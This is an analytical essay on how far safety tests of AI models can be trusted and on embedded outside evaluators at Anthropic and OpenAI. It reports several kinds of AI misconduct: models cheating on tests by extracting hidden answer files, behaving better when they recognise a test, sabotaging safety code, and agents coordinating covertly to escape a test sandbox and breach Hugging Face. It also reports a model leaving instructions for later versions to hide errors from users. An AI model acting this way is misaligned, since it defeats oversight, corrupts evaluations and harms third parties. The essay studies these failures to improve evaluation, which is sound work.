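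Critics mainly doubt that tests of an opaque model hold outside the tests. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), reliabilism makes the chance of forming a true belief equal to the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations", so a score means little until someone specifies those situations. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that comparing two parties' reliability can give different results at different levels of detail. For example, a diagnostic program might be more accurate than doctors across all patients but less accurate for children. A doctor treating a sick child couldn't then use the program's overall record to decide whether to believe it or her own judgement.

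Durán can accept part of this, because he defines reliability as a tendency to do well over an appropriate range of cases, not only as a past record. But to apply that definition, somebody has to know the range. A hospital that buys software for reading brain scans can compare its patients and scanners with those in the trial. A company that sells a general-purpose model has no comparable list of features to check, because its customers may ask the model for anything.

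Durán and Pozzi also acknowledge a problem with rare failures. On their account, a medical system can count as reliable even if it tells one cancer patient she is healthy, because it only has to be right more often than not. This standard is far too low for the filter, and it hardly applies to the virus claim, which a single well-documented success could refute. Reliabilism therefore gives a hospital good reason to use a well-tested program that nobody can explain, but it gives much less support to a claim that a model will never do something.

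### When a score measures something else

A test may not measure what it is meant to measure, even within its own range. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects that developers long used to compare how well models write code. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

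Faulty checks make a model look worse at programming than it is, and remembered answers make it look better, so a customer who saw only the total score could not tell how much each had affected it. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability, though companies had been citing it in their announcements for well over a year.

In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated "time horizon" changed greatly depending on how METR scored the cases in which the model cheated (METR 2026). The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden files that described the expected answer.

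| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The first row estimates how long a task the model can finish within the rules. The last row estimates how long a task it can pass by any means, including cheating, so it is a poor guide to work where there is no hidden answer to find. Excluding the cheating, a compromise between the two, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

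METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research. That seems sensible, but the conclusion rested mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test: the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that the developer, OpenAI, had shared.

The same problem could affect the virus claim. If a model passes a written biology test because the questions were in its training data, testers will overestimate how much it could help someone in a laboratory. They will underestimate that help if the model fails because the answer key is wrong.

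### Models that recognise a test

A well-designed test can still mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, first attracted notice in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was searching a long document for an out-of-place sentence and wrote that someone might have put it there to see whether it was paying attention.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI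 did better than that company's older ones.

Some of the models' skill at telling tests from real use may have been sensitivity to style. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the researchers corrected for this. The researchers also asked the models directly whether they were seeing a test. A model in the middle of a task may never consider that question, and if it does, it may not act differently.

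Testers often look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that this can miss a lot. They built simple detectors that read the internal activity of six openly available models, and in every model the best detector separated test questions from ordinary chats clearly better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. Models were also not noticeably more likely to mention a test on the questions that the detectors rated most test-like. The test questions differed from the chats in subject and style, so the detectors may have picked up something other than recognition of a test, but the lack of any mention of a test is still poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed one.

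Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were in a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing the internal signals for test recognition changed whether a model complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. These results may all be right, since the researchers studied different models and kinds of behaviour, but a tester with a new model wouldn't know which result applied.

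In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take "covert actions", such as secretly withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, and they could not rule it out as a partial cause of the improvement.

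A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. If *r* is its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, and *a* is the share of tests it recognises, testers will see a rate of

*r* × (1 − *a*) = 1% × 0.1 = 0.1%

In ten million real uses, the testers would expect 10,000 cases of misbehaviour and get 100,000. If the model also mistook a fifth of real uses for tests, it would behave well in those too, and the number would fall to 80,000, still eight times the expected number.

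Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the model recognises most of them. Suppose a model has a real failure rate of 1%, but recognises about 900 of 1,000 tests and passes all of those. The remaining 100 would produce one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that they would produce none. In that case, applying the rule of three to all 1,000 tests would put the failure rate below 0.3%. The correct upper bound is 3%, because only about 100 tests were informative, but testers can make that correction only if they know how many tests the model recognised.

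An improved score can also be ambiguous. In the same example, if further training raised the share of recognised tests from 90% to 99%, the observed rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.01% while the model behaved as before in real use. METR had a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It thought that outsiders could not settle this with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

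Heidari and colleagues report, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had so often said it was in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable, so declining was more useful than giving a low figure would have been.

A model's ability to recognize a test matters more for some of the developer's claims than for others. It is hardly a problem for the filter if the filter is a separate, simpler program that responds the same way whoever sends the request. It is a bigger problem for the virus claim, because a model might deliberately do badly on a biology test. Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no consequences.

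### Narrow training with broad effects

Limiting a claim to one subject assumes that what happens in other subjects won't affect it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of preregistered questions, the rate was about 6%.

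The intention implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code. When the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class, the training did not make the model hostile on other subjects. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, and it gave hostile answers only when the phrase was there. Testers who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

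Later researchers got stronger effects from more ordinary material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Even a very small model, with half a billion parameters, showed the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI reported finding internal patterns linked to the behaviour and largely reversing it by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

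In all these experiments, researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, so a hospital that adapts a model using accurate records has less to fear. But in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that misbehavior can arise more naturally. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

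When they tried to repair the model with standard safety training, it behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself. Someone who tested it only in conversations would have passed it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, but developers can use this remedy only if they know that the cheating is taking place.

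This is another reason not to assume that a test result for one version of a model applies to the next. If the invented developer retrains its model to be better at accounting, the old result on viruses may still hold, but the developer can't show that it does just by pointing out that the retraining didn't target biology.

### A test that reached a real company

The attack behind California's lawsuit began in July 2026 as a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task with little supervision, and tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped these limits and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data, and copied some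 private test material into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that earlier training had reinforced the main model's attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system, and that these attempts had become more common during that training.

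METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their reasoning text, the reason they gave most often for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and suspected that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't help them.

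This complicates the worked example, in which a model that recognised a test behaved well. These agents also knew they were in a test, and much of what they did was because of it. A developer that worried only about models hiding bad behaviour during tests would have missed this danger.

A test of one agent at a time would probably have missed it too. One agent hesitated because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems seemed wrong, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others read the board and refused to take part. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, called the situation "a mess" and told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a system and then to many agents together.

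A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's monitoring software read its models' reasoning during many other activities, but it wasn't running on these tests.

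After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than 100-fold. If that is right, ordinary ChatGPT users should expect such attempts far less often than the July behaviour suggests. But the reduced rate may still be too high. If agents did this in one run in 50 without ChatGPT's setup and one in 5,000 with it, a million runs would still produce 200 attempts. OpenAI also measured the reduction itself, using a test that a model might recognise as a test.

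The incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's test environment than about what its models do for customers, and the outside investigation did not cover safeguards or check OpenAI's account. The incident does show that a laboratory can't assume a test will have no effects outside the test environment. Testers who remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do need containment that works against any capability they discover.

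### What other evidence can restore

Tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals, which he considered really good news. Developers and customers can also gather other evidence and take precautions, though each addresses only part of the problem.

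Field monitoring lets a company observe real use instead of guessing at it. In the worked example, testers expected 10 failures in 10,000 uses, but the real number would be about 100. Monitoring software that caught only half of those failures would still find about 50, and the company would know that the testers' estimate was too low. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

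Monitoring finds failures only after they begin. This is acceptable when a model gives poor travel advice, but much less so when it helps someone grow a virus, because that person won't report it. Monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning also depends on the model writing down what matters. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to produce more acceptable reasoning, because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions.

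Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might restore some confidence in the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. If testers could do this reliably, then in the worked example they would see the full 1% instead of 0.1%.

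Testers can't yet be sure that adjusting a model's internals will make it behave in a test as it would outside one. Hua and colleagues knew what behaviour they had trained into their model, but someone testing a new model doesn't know what behaviour to look for. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, strong adjustments made one model return empty answers, which would ruin a test. Durán and Pozzi's objection applies here too, because testers need evidence that the tool for reading the model is accurate. They can get some evidence by trying the tool on models with known faults, but this relies on an ordinary reliabilist argument. Outsiders would also need access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give.

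A staged release gives the developer time to correct a mistake while few people are exposed to it. The developer might start with 20 hospitals, watch what happens, and then expand. This works well for common failures, but if a model fails once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that the first 10,000 uses will show nothing wrong. Early customers may also differ from later ones in important ways. The developer can learn a lot about medical errors from 20 hospitals, but almost nothing about how well the filter stops a determined chemist.

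Restricting how a model is used is the most effective way to restore a limited domain. Suppose a hospital uses the model only to label brain scans "urgent" or "routine", and the model has no internet access and can't produce any other output. The hospital can test it on scans like those it will see, so the range of cases that reliabilists need is fairly clear. If training on some other subject has given the model hostile opinions, it can't express them. It may still misread scans, but doctors can check for that.

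The limits in this case come from ordinary software around the model, which engineers can inspect, rather than from the model's own tendencies. OpenAI's test environment also relied on such software, and its agents found flaws that nobody knew about. But a program that can only return one of two words is much easier to contain than an agent that has general tools and is skilled at breaking into computers.

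A developer can't sell a general assistant on these terms, because customers pay for it to do things nobody listed in advance. The developer can remove some tools, block some subjects and restrict its most capable models to certain customers, and each restriction makes the tests more informative about the uses that remain. Customers still depend on the developer to notice when its model behaves in ways the tests didn't predict, and to tell them.

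## Outside evaluators inside the companies in 2026

Customers would depend less on a developer to report surprises if outsiders worked inside the company and could see them too. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models that companies gave them access to. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined deception, computer attacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), some evaluators think that reviewing a model only at the end of development misses behaviour that appears during training or when the company's own staff use it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff.

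### The September pledges

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and pledged that Anthropic would give them employee-level access. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

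"Employee-level access" is too vague to check because employees have different levels of access. On October 14, METR proposed a more precise standard, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee who studies similar questions. Someone investigating whether models deceive their users would then see whatever the company's own deception researchers see. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

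The companies were meanwhile negotiating what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms that emerged later are a better guide than either account, and they vary by evaluator.

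### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

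Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or model architecture. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

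Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Readers will therefore know if the two disagree about a removal, but they won't be able to judge who is right.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it has already published a pilot review of the previous report. The hypothetical developer's virus claim needs this kind of narrow check. However, Anthropic could refuse to let SecureBio publish a critical review. People would probably notice if the review never appeared, because Anthropic has announced it, but they wouldn't know why it was missing.

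Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. The evaluators' inexperience is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on drafts, since newcomers may misunderstand what they see, but a weaker reason to require approval, because Anthropic could correct a mistaken report after it appears.

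### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table shows what each will do.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and staff contacts |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably also its monitoring software | The first assessment covers only that run |
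| Transluce | The tests of model behaviour that OpenAI runs after training | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to checking specific claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not give models an incentive for "subversion", that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

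The first claim needs checking because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo could refute the claim about internal use by finding one clear attempt at subversion, but if it found none, it might have missed one. The claim about tests has the same problem, and a model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. To check the last claim, Apollo could provoke a model into subversion and see whether the monitoring software detected it, though a real attempt might look different.

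Apollo will be able to examine relevant code, training data and training records, and to question intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will have difficulty checking that promise, because a company can often claim that an embarrassing document contains trade secrets.

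OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under that rule, an engineer worried about how her manager handles safety problems would have little reason to approach Apollo.

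Apollo also has difficulty publishing what it learns in conversation. It must either establish the fact independently or get an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is true. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that OpenAI's monitoring software was off for two weeks in March. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has no logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule stops evaluators from publishing office rumours, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI declined because the information was false or because it was embarrassing.

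METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. It will examine one training run, setting its own priorities and looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review is less extensive than METR proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have only preliminarily agreed on the second assessment, which would cover the monitoring software.

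Transluce published detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions of confidential information. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version, including any finding that an unreleased model deceives its testers, which the public won't see.

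Goodfire will use its tools for studying the inside of models to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. The work may well make the models safer, but it does not provide an independent judgement of whether the fixes worked.

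### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

None of the terms gives OpenAI a veto over an evaluator's conclusions, which some early reporting had suggested it wanted. But the terms still fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviewing employees was important because they "help you find your blind spots".

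Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what evaluators may investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The terms that Apollo and Transluce published support the factual part of the criticism. But different terms are not suspicious in themselves, since an evaluator studying training needs different records from one studying the tests that follow it.

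OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It says each evaluator gets the access its work needs. Reuters reported another reason for limiting access, which Anthropic shares: evaluators might take trade secrets to a competitor. That worry is reasonable because a few pages about how a company trains its models could be worth a great deal to a competitor. But it justifies confidentiality agreements and redactions better than a list of approved employees.

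Anthropic has similar secrets and still gave METR much wider access, so such access must be possible. But Anthropic did this for one evaluator, whose staff had already reviewed its risk reports. OpenAI's terms are also more generous in one respect, because Transluce can publish without OpenAI's approval, while SecureBio needs Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments because they were voluntary, but he thought OpenAI had not met its commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the assessments a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge. Outsiders can check whether it has by asking whether any evaluator can read internal messages and talk privately to any willing employee.

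### What a narrow scope can confirm

An evaluator with a narrow assignment can still find faults in a company's work. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research.

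METR noticed that gap because it was in the argument METR was reading. In November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. A narrow review can therefore lead to a wider one if the reviewer is free to follow up on what it finds.

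A reviewer who mostly sees the evidence the company cites has trouble telling what it omitted. In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR noted that much of the evidence for Anthropic's claims was in the public version, including test results, observations of models in use and descriptions of safeguards. A reviewer can use that evidence only to judge whether the conclusion follows from it.

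Suppose the hypothetical developer lets an evaluator check whether it ran its virus tests as described and whether its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. With the test records and a supply of new requests, she can answer both questions well. In the same month, an engineer notices unexplained data transfers. The evaluator's assignment doesn't cover them because nobody had thought of them. She has no access to the network records, and if the engineer can speak to her only through the company, she will probably never hear about the transfers. An evaluator with employee-like access might read about them in a message between two teams, or the engineer might ask her about them at lunch.

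OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, which shows how much can depend on such chance discoveries. An outsider with access to both the team that saw an agent reach the internet and the people who handled the later outage might have connected the two events. She might also have missed the connection, as OpenAI's own staff did with the same information.

Wide access has disadvantages too. An evaluator who can look at anything has no obvious point at which to stop, and a report that she found nothing alarming is hard to disprove. She may also come to like the people she works with and start to see problems as they do. A narrow assignment at least commits both sides to a question in advance. Outsiders therefore have reason to want evaluators who check specific claims but are also free to investigate other things. METR's assignment at OpenAI partly combines specific checks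 with this freedom, but only within a single training run.

### What six people cannot cover

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that big banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, but warned that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

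An example with invented numbers illustrates Krell's point. If six people each read 50 records of a model's work a day for 80 working days, they will read 24,000 records. They would almost certainly see a kind of misbehaviour that appears in one record in 1,000, because it would turn up about 24 times. If it appeared in one record in a million, they would have only about a 2% chance of seeing it.

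Instead of reading records at random, the evaluators can read those that the company's monitoring software flags as suspicious, but they will then tend to miss whatever the software misses. That is why METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring matters. They can also use AI to read the records, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, for which they had a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they reported that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong and overconfident.

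Even a much larger team couldn't check some things. METR's staff can't see Anthropic's customer data, so they can't read customers' conversations to see how often a safeguard fails in real use. At the hypothetical developer, evaluators under the same terms could test the filter but couldn't search real conversations for dangerous requests it had let through. The restriction protects customers' privacy, and the company could partly make up for it by giving evaluators counts of failures, though they would have to trust those counts.

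Embedded evaluators also can't establish whether the directors would keep the promise to stop. They could learn whether the staff take it seriously, whether anyone has planned for a halt, and how managers responded to smaller warnings. If the directors decided to break the promise, the evaluators might be among the first outsiders to know, and what they could do would depend on their right to publish.

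### Who vouches for the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company can reasonably screen outsiders before showing them its secrets, but it could also use the screening to keep out a known critic. Evaluators would reduce that risk by reporting whom the company rejected, as Transluce has promised to do for refused requests for access.

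Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, equipment and office space. This addresses the usual worry about auditors being paid by the companies they assess. But Transluce hopes for a deeper assessment in early 2027, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review, so both evaluators have a reason to avoid offending the company that decides. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and got the widest access of any evaluator in October, which is some evidence that evaluators can criticise a company without losing access. One case can't show that other evaluators would fare as well, particularly those without METR's reputation.

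*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that evaluators may come from AI companies and still own shares in them, or may hope to work for one later. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at OpenAI next year has a motive to be agreeable that payment records won't show. The companies are more worried about staff who go to a competitor. One measure under discussion in October would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside.

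Goodfire's position is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI may consider buying it again, which would give Goodfire's owners a large financial interest in OpenAI's good opinion.

### Auditors, rating agencies and boiler inspectors

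The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Transluce's pilot is unpaid, so it does not have this conflict of interest. Goodfire's work has more of a conflict, whatever OpenAI is paying, because Goodfire is helping to correct the models it observes. If it later reassured the public about one of those models, it would be judging its own work.

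Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to rate each package. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but it didn't stop them from giving undeserved ratings. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas an agency that was too strict would have lost business immediately.

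AI developers could shop for evaluators in the same way, by renewing the agreements of those who found the fewest problems. They have less reason to do so now than banks did, because a bank couldn't easily sell a package without a good rating, while a developer can release a model whatever Apollo or METR thinks of it. Giving evaluators more power would give developers more reason to choose lenient ones, for example if a favourable report protected a company from lawsuits or became a condition of release.

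Koivula and Tlaie prefer the example of the German technical inspection associations, known as TÜVs. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV organisations now inspect cars and certify medical devices, among other things. The original association had a strong reason to inspect carefully because, as the insurer, it might have to pay for an explosion if its inspectors overlooked a cracked plate. It had this incentive even though the inspectors worked for an association of the businesses they inspected, which sounds worse than Andersen's position.

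This incentive would be hard to reproduce for AI. A boiler explosion does limited damage, and enough boilers exploded for insurers to learn what to charge. No insurer has comparable experience of viruses grown with a model's help, and the damage from one could exceed anything an insurer could pay. Koivula and Tlaie concede that the scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and want strong liability laws to support it. Boiler inspectors also knew what a dangerous crack looked like, whereas an evaluator reading a model's training records may not recognise a sign of danger.

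Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay evaluators. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period. A developer could no longer dismiss an evaluator it disliked, which would address most of the concern about developers shopping for favorable evaluators. But it could still threaten to leave the fund if contributions were voluntary. They also suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, so an independent board would have to control the fund from the start.

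### Licensing the verifiers

Governments could also take the choice of evaluators partly out of the companies' hands by licensing the evaluators. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the nonprofit Fathom, argued for this in the publication Transformer. He wanted the government to set standards and licensed organisations to check whether developers meet them, which he said would "insulate the facts" from political choices. As Scholl describes Fathom's scheme, developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from a licensed organisation and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. An organisation that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence. In July, Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework so far for third-party verification.

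Scholl called the idea "catastrophically flawed". He pointed out that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept them out of politics. He also expected verifiers to behave like the rating agencies, doing the minimum the government required and competing for clients on speed and price. Customers might not object, because some would expect a lightly checked model to have better features, and much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. He did not expect penalties to help much either, since the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thought it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods.

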